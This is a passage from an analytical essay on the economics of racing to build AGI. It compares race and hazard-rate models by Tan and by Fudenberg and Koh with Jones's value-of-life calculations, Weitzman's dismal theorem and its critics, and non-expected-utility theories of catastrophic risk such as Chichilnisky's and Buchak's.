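Tan attributes the difference from RAND's result to timing. The countries in RAND's model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's states are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also already racing, and they stop. The choice depends on whether the rival would respond. If one of these firms knew that its rival would never stop, then in the example with delayed news it would do better to race whatever the hazard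 rate, much as Tan predicts.

Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a state that can retaliate and chooses to wait will probably survive, so waiting has a payoff of about 0. Only attacking risks D, so a larger D deters attack. The threshold for attacking has the same formula as the survival threshold, with q now the probability that a first strike fails. AGI would be like this too if a state that held back could count on its rival to do the same.

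Tan partly accepts the point. If monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a state would ignore the race and wait for the survival threshold. Tan expects a rush to deploy once the rival comes close. There is also some tension within the model, because safety improves with research time, but the comparison between leading and following leaves out the safety a state could gain if both waited.

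The models also differ in that Tan makes the catastrophe worse, while Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely and always set the loss equal to the firm's future profits. If a disaster cost a firm twice its future profits, the firm would stop at half the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh accordingly note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about others' losses.

Greater danger can still prolong a race if the risk persists after the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that leaves behind a permanent risk of collapse. Because stopping does not remove this risk, a firm considers only how much risk further development would add. Suppose the discount rate is 5%, the permanent hazard rate is 5% a year, and another year of development would add 1 percentage point to that hazard rate. The firm stops when its profit growth falls to 10%. With a permanent hazard rate of 15%,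 it would continue until growth fell to 5%, because it would have less expected future profit to lose.

### The case for risk neutrality

Risk-neutral payoffs are attractive because they keep the mathematics manageable. Tan's thresholds fit on one line, and Fudenberg and Koh's rule compares two rates. With curved utility, a modeller would also need to know each player's wealth and choose a value for total ruin. The cancellation doesn't need risk neutrality, as long as ruin is equally bad for the leader and the follower.

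A stronger argument is that the models produce too much risk-taking without any unusual preferences. Fudenberg and Koh stress that their result arises "even with risk-neutral, patient agents". In their contest for a prize, the firms run a 78% risk of disaster when they compete but would choose a 22% risk if they could agree, and their attitude to risk is the same in both cases. The conclusion that competition makes a race more dangerous therefore doesn't depend on anyone being reckless.

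This argument supports the direction of the result better than it supports the specific numbers. Hazard rates of 10% or 20% a year separate racing from pacing only for firms that lose nothing but profit and value it linearly. For other decision-makers, the boundaries could be at very different rates.

There is an argument from finance that firms in particular might be risk-neutral. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies lose little when one fails, so they may want each company to maximise expected profit even if they are cautious with their own savings. This argument works for risks that affect companies separately, such as a failed drug trial. But diversified shareholders would still lose everything if a catastrophe ruined every company at once, and extinction would also kill them.

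Diversified shareholders also have little reason to want a race. Someone with equal stakes in both firms gains nothing when one takes market share from the other. In the contest for a prize, such an owner would want both firms to stop after one period instead of 3.5. Firms that served such owners would not race as the model predicts. The firms in the model behave more like companies whose owners or managers have a stake in only one firm.

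Tan borrows the "risk-neutral world" of option pricing theory to describe how the value of AGI changes over time, but that theory doesn't justify assuming that states are risk-neutral. Traders can price an option as if everyone were risk-neutral because they can offset its risk by buying and selling the underlying asset. Nobody can offset the risk of extinction this way, since no asset pays out afterwards. Tan's results don't rely on this part of the theory, because the thresholds depend only on payoffs at the moment of deployment. The assumption of risk-neutral states therefore needs a separate justification.

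### Limited liability

A firm that maximises expected profit may still take risks that look reckless, because it can't lose more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. People or firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, since a court can't make them pay for all of it.

In the race game, for example, with W = 10 and D = 90, a player will accept up to a 10% risk of catastrophe to win. Suppose the player is a firm, D is the compensation it would owe its victims, and its assets are worth only 10. The firm can then lose at most 10, so it will accept a risk of up to 50%.

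Limited liability can even make a firm act as if it liked risk. Suppose the same firm can earn 2 for certain, or take an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 40. The gamble loses 5 on average, so a risk-neutral firm that had to pay for all its losses would refuse it. But limited liability caps this firm's loss at 10, so it gains 10 on average and accepts. An observer who looked only at the full gains and losses would conclude that the firm likes risk, although it is risk-neutral about its own money.

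Fudenberg and Koh's firms have the same kind of cap on their losses. A disaster costs them only their future profits, however much it harms everyone else. The firms therefore take some of the risk because the models leave out other losses, and they would take it even without rivals. In the prize contest, a firm whose rival never started would still run a 44% risk of disaster.

One of Tan's proposed remedies is a penalty that only the leader pays, so it doesn't cancel out. A penalty large enough to restore caution would exceed the assets of any company or state, as Tan acknowledges, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore wants developers to hand over collateral before they deploy, and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

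This may be more practical than Tan's formula suggests. In the formula, the leader pays the penalty only if a catastrophe happens, while under the proposal it forfeits the collateral for any uncertified deployment. In the earlier example with q at 20%, raising the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 37.5 requires a penalty of 100 if the leader pays only after a catastrophe, but only 20 if it is certain to forfeit the collateral. Even so, Tan accepts that a leader might regard the collateral as a reasonable price for dominating its rivals.

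Because limited liability protects the owners' other money, the value of a company may be a fair guide to what they stand to lose in an ordinary industrial accident. An executive who expected to die in the catastrophe would lose much more, and a model with payoffs in profit leaves this loss out.

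## The view that utility is far from linear in money when survival is at stake

Economists put money values on risks to life, and governments use these values to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The method works for small risks, but money is a poor measure of the loss from large ones, because a person can't spend it if she dies and each extra dollar benefits her less if she lives.

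### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their annual risk of death. Together they receive $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies each year. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. Economists estimate this value mostly by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs, but also from surveys and what people pay for safer products. The estimates vary widely. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a value of about 100 times annual consumption per person and hopes only that it is accurate to within a factor of ten.

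Hardly any of these workers would agree to be killed for $10 million. We can see why from an equation that Weitzman gives for the extra consumption A that a person would need in return for a probability q of death. If her present consumption is 1 and death has a utility of 0, then

(1 − q) × u(1 + A) = u(1).

If a person's relative risk aversion (gamma) is 2 and her value of a statistical life is 100 times her annual consumption, her utility is u(c) = 101 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to its current level. To accept a 0.1% risk of death, she needs an extra 0.11 of a year's consumption, close to the 0.10 we would get by multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life. She needs 1.01 rather than 0.50 for a 0.5% risk, and about 9.9 rather than 0.9 for a 0.9% risk. Above 0.99%, no sum is enough, because her utility can never exceed 101. She would accept larger risks if she could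 spread the money over many years, but there would still be a limit.

People can't pay more than they have, so there is a limit to what they would pay to avoid a risk. The value of a statistical life therefore measures the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk only. Multiplying it by a large probability doesn't give the price of a large risk, and multiplying it by the world's population doesn't give the price of extinction.

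### Trading growth for a risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, working paper 2023, journal version 2024) applies this way of valuing life to a society with no rivals. AI makes the society richer, but each year of using it brings some probability of killing everyone. Jones asks how long the society should keep using AI.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the utility function with constant gamma to each year's consumption and adds a constant, a:

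u(c) = a + c^(1 − gamma) / (1 − gamma), with u(c) = a + ln c when gamma = 1.

The constant does not affect choices between amounts of consumption, but when death is a possible outcome with a utility of 0, the constant determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. With gamma above 1 and no constant, the formula gives every living person a negative utility, which implies that death is better than life at any level of consumption.

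If another year of AI raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability h of extinction, the society should continue as long as

h × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is marginal utility, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million for a 40-year-old American with about 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

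The risk-neutral firms in *Racing to Ruin* continue as long as their profit growth exceeds the hazard rate, which is the same rule with v equal to 1. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, such a firm would accept a hazard rate of up to 10%, while Jones's society would accept only 1.7%. This sixfold difference does not depend on curvature, because v starts at 6 whatever gamma is. Fudenberg and Koh note that in this kind of model, the level of utility relative to death determines how much risk of dying a person will accept for more consumption.

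Gamma matters later, because it determines how fast v rises as people get richer. If we set present consumption at 1 and choose the constant so that v starts at 6, v(c) is 6 + ln c when gamma is 1, 7c − 1 when it is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when it is 3. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the society should stop when v reaches 10. When gamma is 1, this takes 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a total extinction risk of 33%. When gamma is 2, it takes 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. When gamma is 3, it takes 2.4 years, with consumption up 27% and a total risk of 2%.

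If the hazard rate is 2%, the society should never start, whatever its gamma, because 2% times 6 is 12% and growth is only 10%. With logarithmic utility, doubling the annual risk changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. Jones says both hazard rates are made up, but the comparison still shows that we can conclude little from the model without a good estimate of the risk.

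People within one society would also disagree about how much risk to accept, because richer people gain less from growth and lose more by dying. At gamma = 2, someone with half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a hazard rate of up to 4% for the same growth. Someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%.

### A ceiling on the prize

When gamma is above 1, utility in Jones's model can never exceed the constant a, however much people consume. With v at 6, a is 7 for gamma = 2 and 6.5 for gamma = 3. A person with a utility of 6 can therefore gain at most 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second by getting richer, but she loses 6 if she dies.

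To apply these numbers to the race game, suppose that victory permanently multiplies a player's consumption, the catastrophe kills her, and otherwise her consumption stays at 1. Then D is 6, W is the utility gained from the extra consumption, and q* is still W/(W + D).

| gamma | q* if victory doubles consumption | q* if it multiplies it by 10 | q* if it multiplies it by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
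| 0 | 14.3% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

The top row uses linear utility with a constant of 5, which also makes v equal to 6. This player would accept almost any risk for a big enough fortune. The player with gamma = 2 would accept only about one percentage point more risk for a thousandfold increase than for a tenfold one, and no fortune would make her accept a risk of more than one in seven. These are the risks a player would run if the other side paused.

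Jones gets lower limits from a second model, in which the risk is a single event and consumption would grow at 2% a year without AI. At gamma = 2, a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once is worth a risk of up to 7.1%. This is half the one in seven above, because ordinary growth would eventually produce much of the same gain. At gamma = 3 the limit is 2.6%. If gamma is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and counts it in favour of a gamma above 1. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but his caution about singularities then comes partly from a prior judgement that people ought to be cautious about them.

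### When the technology also saves lives

So far the only gain considered has been higher consumption. Jones also supposes that AI halves the death rate from other causes, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

| gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
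|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At gamma = 2, halving the death rate makes the acceptable risk of extinction almost six times as large. Jones writes that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as that risk. The utility of each year has an upper limit, which restricts the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. By his formula, halving the death rate would make a 25.8% risk acceptable at gamma = 2 even if AI added nothing to growth.

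This partly supports the reader who argued that the heads of AI companies might accept a high risk because they hope to escape ageing. But Jones's result holds only if, apart from discounting, a later year is worth as much as an earlier one. Friedman's patient, who needed thirty years to raise children, valued her later years more than that. Someone who mainly wanted to see her existing children grow up would value her later years less, and would accept a smaller risk than the table gives.

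When Jones lowers the discount rate, so that later years count for more, the limit on acceptable extinction risk for a singularity at gamma = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%. This is partly because the birth rate stays the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50%.

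All these limits treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. As Jones acknowledges, many people think that extinction is worse. If they are right, all the limits are too high.

### Paying to reduce the risk

A society can also give up consumption to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

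If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, make a similar case about nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending than governments undertake, and they object that appeals to the distant future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

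The Covid comparison supports less spending than the calculation from the value of life. Avoiding a 0.3% risk of death should be worth $30,000 per person, but the 4% of GDP spent on Covid was less than $4,000 per person. If the spending had removed the whole risk, each life saved would have cost less than $1.4 million. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, each life could have cost ten times as much. The effectiveness of the spending therefore matters as much as the value of a life, and that effectiveness is hard to estimate for AI. In an article on Jones's work, Gilson (2026) describes two different dangers. Someone could use AI to make a deadly virus, or a superintelligent AI could itself wipe people out. Spending that reduces the first danger might do little to reduce the second.

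### The dismal theorem

In Jones's models, extinction has a known probability and causes a finite loss. Weitzman studied what happens when we know neither the probability nor the size of the loss, with climate change as his example. He called the result the dismal theorem because it seems to keep cost-benefit analysis from giving a definite answer.

Weitzman asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. The answer is proportional to expected marginal utility, which is the probability-weighted average of c^(−gamma). Here c is future consumption after any climate damage, measured relative to consumption today. At gamma = 2, each tenfold fall in consumption multiplies marginal utility by 100, so marginal utility is 1 at today's level of consumption, 100 at a tenth of it, and 10,000 at a hundredth.

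Whether average marginal utility is finite depends on whether the probabilities of larger falls in consumption shrink faster than marginal utility rises. Suppose the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve centred on today's level, with a standard deviation of one tenfold change. A fall of eleven powers of ten is then about 36,000 times less likely than a fall of ten, but marginal utility is only 100 times higher. The more extreme outcome so adds less to the average than the milder one, and the average is finite.

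But this assumes that we know the standard deviation. In practice we have to estimate it from limited data, so we can never quite rule out a larger value. If we average over all the possible values, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution. This has a fat tail, so the probability of a large fall declines only as a power of the number of tenfold steps, which is slower than exponentially. If that power is 10, a fall of eleven steps is about 39% as likely as a fall of ten, while marginal utility is still 100 times higher. Each further step now adds more than the last, so average marginal utility is infinite. More data would raise the power, but this only moves the problem to more extreme outcomes. The problem arises for every gamma above 0.

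Weitzman keeps the average finite by adding a floor, a starvation level of consumption below which people die. He calculates the floor from a "VSL-like parameter", which resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation or to life on Earth. At gamma = 2, a value of 100 times consumption puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption, and a value of 1,000 times puts it at about 0.1%. He proves that expected marginal utility grows without limit as this parameter does, however much data we have.

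The floor matters in practice only if disastrous outcomes are likely enough to deserve attention. He used 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, with an allowance for further gases released by warming, to estimate a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates extremely crude, and argued that such uncertainty makes the tail more important.

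### Replies to the theorem

The Yale economist William Nordhaus objected that the infinity comes from how the utility function behaves near zero consumption. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that might destroy the Earth and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, we should spend the money however small the probability of a collision, even if it is one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

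He also shows that a fat tail is not enough to produce the result. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail, expected utility is finite whenever gamma is below k + 2. For example, it is finite when k = 1.5 and gamma = 2.5, but not when k = 1 and gamma = 3.5. Weitzman gets an infinite result more easily because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which leaves much more probability close to zero.

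Nordhaus used two databases of past economic disasters and found that large falls in consumption were too rare to produce the theorem's result. This is useful evidence about depressions and wars but weak evidence about extinction, which can't appear in an economic record. Another objection is that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would cause the same losses under every policy, so those losses wouldn't affect which policy to choose. The loss from ruin cancels out of Tan's race for the same reason.

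Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He argues that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense, and that any bound on it makes the expectation finite even with a fat tail. With a bound, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one, because the worst outcomes no longer outweigh everything else and a thin-tailed distribution may put more probability on outcomes that are merely bad.

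### Why utility might have to be bounded

The argument for bounding utility is much older than the dispute over climate change. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2^n dollars if this takes n tosses. The expected payoff is infinite, because each possible value of n contributes one dollar to it, but nobody would pay a fortune to play. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value the logarithm of their wealth, which would make the game worth 4 dollars to someone with no other money.

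In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the game pays e^(2^n) dollars, the utility of the prize is 2^n and the expected utility is infinite. We can construct such a game for any utility function without an upper limit. The dismal theorem is roughly the same puzzle with losses in place of prizes.

The economist Kenneth Arrow later argued that utility must have both a ceiling and a floor for people to have consistent preferences among all such gambles. A utility function with constant gamma can't have both, because it has no ceiling when gamma is 1 or less and no floor when gamma is 1 or more. Jones's function with gamma = 2 has a ceiling but no floor, but the missing floor doesn't matter in his model because survivors only get richer. Weitzman had to add a floor because his model is about getting poorer.

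A player who assigns a finite value to the catastrophe must also accept the continuity axiom. Someone who would not take one pill from a billion, one of which is lethal, for any amount of money might reject that axiom.

### Choosing the bound

The critics are right that the infinity depends on how utility behaves near zero. A floor removes the infinity but leaves a large finite number, whose size depends on how low the floor is set. Nobody knows how to choose that level, so a floor alone doesn't tell us what to do, as Weitzman argued in the original paper. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

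One of his examples shows this without a fat tail. In it, the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%. If gamma is 2 and survival is worth 1,000 times consumption at the rate of exchange for small risks, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. His utility function gives the following figures for other values.

| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | gamma = 1 | gamma = 2 | gamma = 3 |
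|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 39% | 33% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 83% | 70% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 98% | 90% |

Raising gamma from 1 to 3 changes the answer by at most 30 percentage points, while changing the value of survival moves it from about 5% to 90% or more. Greater curvature slightly reduces the payment, because each further cut in consumption lowers utility by more.

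There is good evidence that utility is strongly curved in consumption. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible gamma based on a wide variety of studies, and much of macroeconomics uses values of 1 or more. This is enough to reject linear utility for a player whose prize is a large increase in personal consumption. The evidence is weaker for players who want power or longer lives, since these may not lose value as quickly as money does.

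The value of survival has much less evidence behind it. Jones's figure of 6 comes from people who accept small risks to their own lives and expect everyone else to survive. Weitzman presumes that the figure for civilisation is much higher, but does not estimate it. In the race game, with gamma at 2 and a victory that multiplies consumption by ten, q* is 13% if v is 6, 1.5% if v is 60, and 0.15% if v is 600. We can't learn which v is right from studies of how people save, insure and invest, because players with any of these values would make the same choices about money.

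## The view that expected utility itself fails for catastrophes

We can make a player as cautious as we like by raising the value of survival, but she still obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Some critics think reasonable people break these axioms when death or extinction is a possible outcome. If so, no finite D describes them correctly. The critics disagree about which axiom to give up, and each choice changes the race game differently.

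The examples below use W = 1, L = −0.4 and D = 9. These are the race game's earlier payoffs divided by ten, so q* is still 10% for a player who maximises expected utility.

### When no gain justifies any risk

A player who rejects the continuity axiom for extinction won't build alone at any q above 0, however much she would gain by winning. We can represent her in the table only by making D infinite. W/(W + D) shrinks towards 0 as D grows, so her q* is 0.

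If D is infinite, expected utility cannot rank actions that all carry some risk of catastrophe. Suppose that pausing leaves a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, perhaps from an asteroid, and that building raises it to 20%. Both actions then have an expected utility of minus infinity, although anyone who fears extinction would prefer the smaller risk.

We could instead rank actions by the probability of catastrophe and consider gains only when the probabilities are equal. A player who does this satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity. She pauses if her rival pauses and builds if her rival builds, so the race game is a Stag Hunt at every q between 0 and 1. But if a second project raised the probability of catastrophe by even one in a trillion, pausing would dominate. She would also give up any gain to reduce the risk slightly, which is why Nordhaus objected to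 treating ruin as infinitely bad.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposes a milder change, aimed at monotone continuity, a version of the axiom that Kenneth Arrow used. Under monotone continuity, someone who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it after we replace some of its outcomes with death, as long as the replacement affects only circumstances that are improbable enough. She must therefore accept some risk of death to gain one cent. Chichilnisky (2009) recounts in *The foundations of statistics with black swans* that Arrow admitted this may sound outrageous, but suggested replacing the cent with a billion dollars. Chichilnisky wants a theory in which a person can refuse every risk of death for a cent and still accept a small one for a billion dollars.

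*Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) sets out Chichilnisky's three axioms. The value of a lottery must be linear and continuous in the utilities of its outcomes, sensitive to rare events, and sensitive to frequent events. A ranking is insensitive to rare events if changing the outcomes in sufficiently improbable circumstances can never reverse a preference. Expected utility with monotone continuity is insensitive in this sense. The third axiom excludes rankings in which only rare events matter.

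Chichilnisky proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it is a weighted average of two parts. One part is an ordinary expected utility, and the other puts all its weight on extremely rare events. With a finite number of choices, the result is similar to

λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (utility of the worst outcome),

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The worst outcome keeps its extra weight of 1 − λ however improbable it becomes.

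In the race game, a player with this rule builds alone if q is below the threshold q* = 1 − D/(λ(W + D)). Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 reduces q* from 10% to 5.3%. When λ is 0.9 or less, she never builds alone, because the extra weight on the worst outcome cancels the whole gain from victory. A larger prize could still lead her to build alone, and Chichilnisky wanted the rule to have this flexibility.

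### One pill in a billion

The main evidence for this theory comes from a question that the economist Olivier Chanel emailed to colleagues at a French research centre in quantitative economics in February 1998. He asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who took one and survived would receive a million francs, tax-free. Chanel and Chichilnisky give this as $220,000, though at their exchange rate it was about $169,000. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 said they would refuse.

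Chanel repeated the question in January 2009 with 57 of the original respondents and 63 new ones, and 77 of the 120 refused. Of the 57 who answered both times, 12 had switched from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had become parents or had more children since 1998. One respondent now had two children and wanted no additional risk, however tiny. Another had switched to yes after noticing that everyday life involved much bigger risks for smaller rewards.

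If we simply divide $220,000 by the risk, a refusal implies a value of more than $220 trillion for one life. Chanel and Chichilnisky compare this with the usual estimates of $1.7 million to $7 million. The respondents probably understood the probability, since 84% of the 1998 sample had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

But the refusals don't show that continuity fails, because the question offered only one probability. Someone who refuses a risk of one in a billion may still accept one in a trillion. Three respondents wrote that the amount was not big enough, so a larger one might have persuaded them, which is how a person with a very large but finite D would behave.

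Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, show that curvature alone can explain a refusal. One of their concave utility functions fits a person who counts her life as $7 million of wealth. But the function is hard to believe, because if money is of no use to the dead, she would refuse a two-in-a-billion risk of death no matter how much she was offered. Blasco and Chichilnisky also claim that some respondents would refuse at any probability, which no finite utility function could explain. The published question didn't test this claim.

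People who refuse the pill also accept larger risks for less. The workers who take an extra $1,000 a year for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death run 100,000 times the pill's risk for a small fraction of the money. At the 1% annual death rate that Jones uses, a person runs a one-in-a-billion risk of dying about every three seconds. Someone who refused every such risk, whatever the benefit, could hardly go out to buy a newspaper.

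The question was also hypothetical. Chanel and Chichilnisky defend unpaid answers by citing a review of 74 experiments, in most of which paying people more didn't change their average performance. They add that the respondents were volunteers with no reason to lie. But respondents gave up no real money by refusing an imaginary million francs. When the 2009 respondents rated what had influenced their answers, they gave the highest average rating to their opinion about this type of issue, ahead of their perception of the probability and their family situation. Some may have been expressing disapproval of trading life for money, and might have behaved differently if the money were real.

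An earlier experiment reduced the problem of tiny probabilities. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, asked 50 students about being locked in a room for various periods. They first measured how each student valued periods of detention and weighted probabilities, then introduced a term of 40 years. All the students had behaved as expected utility theory predicts until then, but 52% departed from it when the 40-year term was introduced. Chanel and Chichilnisky report that every answer was compatible with Chichilnisky's axioms. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a theory that allows people either to follow expected utility or to depart from it rules out very little.

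The theory also has difficulty with background risk. The simple formula gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome. Someone who refuses the pill may still die today of something else, so death is the worst outcome whether or not she takes it. The extra term is then the same for both choices and cancels, so the choice depends only on expected utility. Likewise, if pausing carries any risk of extinction, the race game's q* returns to roughly 10%.

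The general version of the theory can avoid this by giving extra weight to particular circumstances instead of the worst outcome. Blasco and Chichilnisky give it to the circumstances in which the person picks the lethal pill. With a life worth $3 million and a payment of $220,000, anyone whose λ is below about 0.93 then refuses no matter how many pills there are. But the axioms don't require putting the extra weight on the pill rather than on a car accident on the way home.

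### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Independence has attracted more criticism than continuity. The best-known counterexample comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented it in 1953. In a common version, people choose between

- $1 million for certain, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

They then choose between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, and
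- a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function allows this. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first answer requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to be more than 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second requires it to be less. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. By independence, removing it should not change which option a person prefers.

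Rank-dependent utility theories explain these answers by letting an outcome's weight depend on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. The economist John Quiggin proposed such a theory in 1982 to describe how people choose. Prospect theory, which researchers often use to study leaders, later included a similar weighting. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that choosing this way can also be rational.

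Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from another way of calculating an expected utility. List the outcomes from worst to best. The player is certain to get at least the worst one. We then add each improvement over the previous outcome, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility replaces each of these probabilities P with r(P):

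REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here uᵢ is the utility of outcome i, and Pᵢ is the probability of that outcome or a better one. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does, and measures how much the person cares about improvements she may not get. If r(P) = P, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², an improvement with an 80% chance counts for 64% of its value, and one with a 30% chance counts for 9%.

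In Buchak's example, someone can take a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up with an expected utility of 4.01. With r(P) = P², the start-up is worth only 3.10, so the person takes the dull job. The same function allows the pair of choices in Allais's paradox. Suppose $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million. In the first choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.99, so the person takes the million. In the second, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.020 and the chance of $1 million 0.012, so the person takes the chance of $5 million.

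In the race game, a player who builds alone is certain of at least −9, and has a probability of 1 − q of doing 10 better. With r(P) = P², building alone is therefore worth

−9 + 10(1 − q)².

This equals the 0 from mutual pausing when (1 − q)² = 0.9, so q* is about 5.1% instead of 10%. The player thinks the catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, but she accepts the same risk as an expected-utility maximiser who thinks it is 18.5 times as bad. We can't tell the two players apart from a single standard gamble.

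We can tell them apart in an even race with no danger (q = 0). An expected-utility maximiser values an even chance of 1 and −0.4 at 0.3, and prefers it to mutual pausing. With r(P) = P², the same gamble is worth −0.05, because the half chance of winning counts as only a quarter. The Deadlock therefore disappears even without danger.

When the other side builds, building remains the best reply, because every function r that Buchak allows gives some weight to the added chance of victory. But the player needs less trust in the other side before she will pause. At q = 20%, she should pause if the other side is at least 10% likely to pause, compared with 36% under expected utility. If both sides build, she has only a 40% chance of winning, which squaring reduces to a weight of 16%.

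### When the probabilities are unknown

Buchak's player still has a single estimate of q. Nobody has seen a superintelligence get out of control, so a range may be more honest. In 1961 Ellsberg described an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black fits both preferences, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second that it is above one third.

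In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility, a rule that fits these choices. For each action, the player works out the lowest expected utility under any probability she finds credible, and she chooses the action for which this is highest.

Suppose she thinks that q is somewhere between 2% and 20%. If she is sure that her rival will pause, her doubt about the technology makes her more cautious. She treats q as 20% and pauses, since building alone would be worth −1. Now suppose that she also puts the probability that her rival will pause between 20% and 80%. The lowest value of pausing is then −1.70, when q is 20% and the rival is 80% likely to build. Building is worth −1.45 in that case, so she builds. She would have paused if she had kept q at 20% but used the middle of the range for the rival, 50%, so her doubt about the rival is what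 leads her to build.

An older rule, maximin, ignores probabilities and chooses the action with the best worst outcome. It has influenced debates about the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious dangers before there is proof of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a limited form of maximin for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but warns that precautions also have dangers and costs. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, following John Rawls, restricts maximin to cases where the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Gardiner also requires that those outcomes be realistic threats.

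A country with no rivals could follow maximin and refuse to build. In the race game, maximin ranks building and pausing equally, because the rival may cause the catastrophe either way and the worst outcome is −9 in both cases. Gardiner's conditions aren't met either, since pausing doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. Maximin can still favour an agreement that reliably stops both sides, because the worst outcome is then the status quo.

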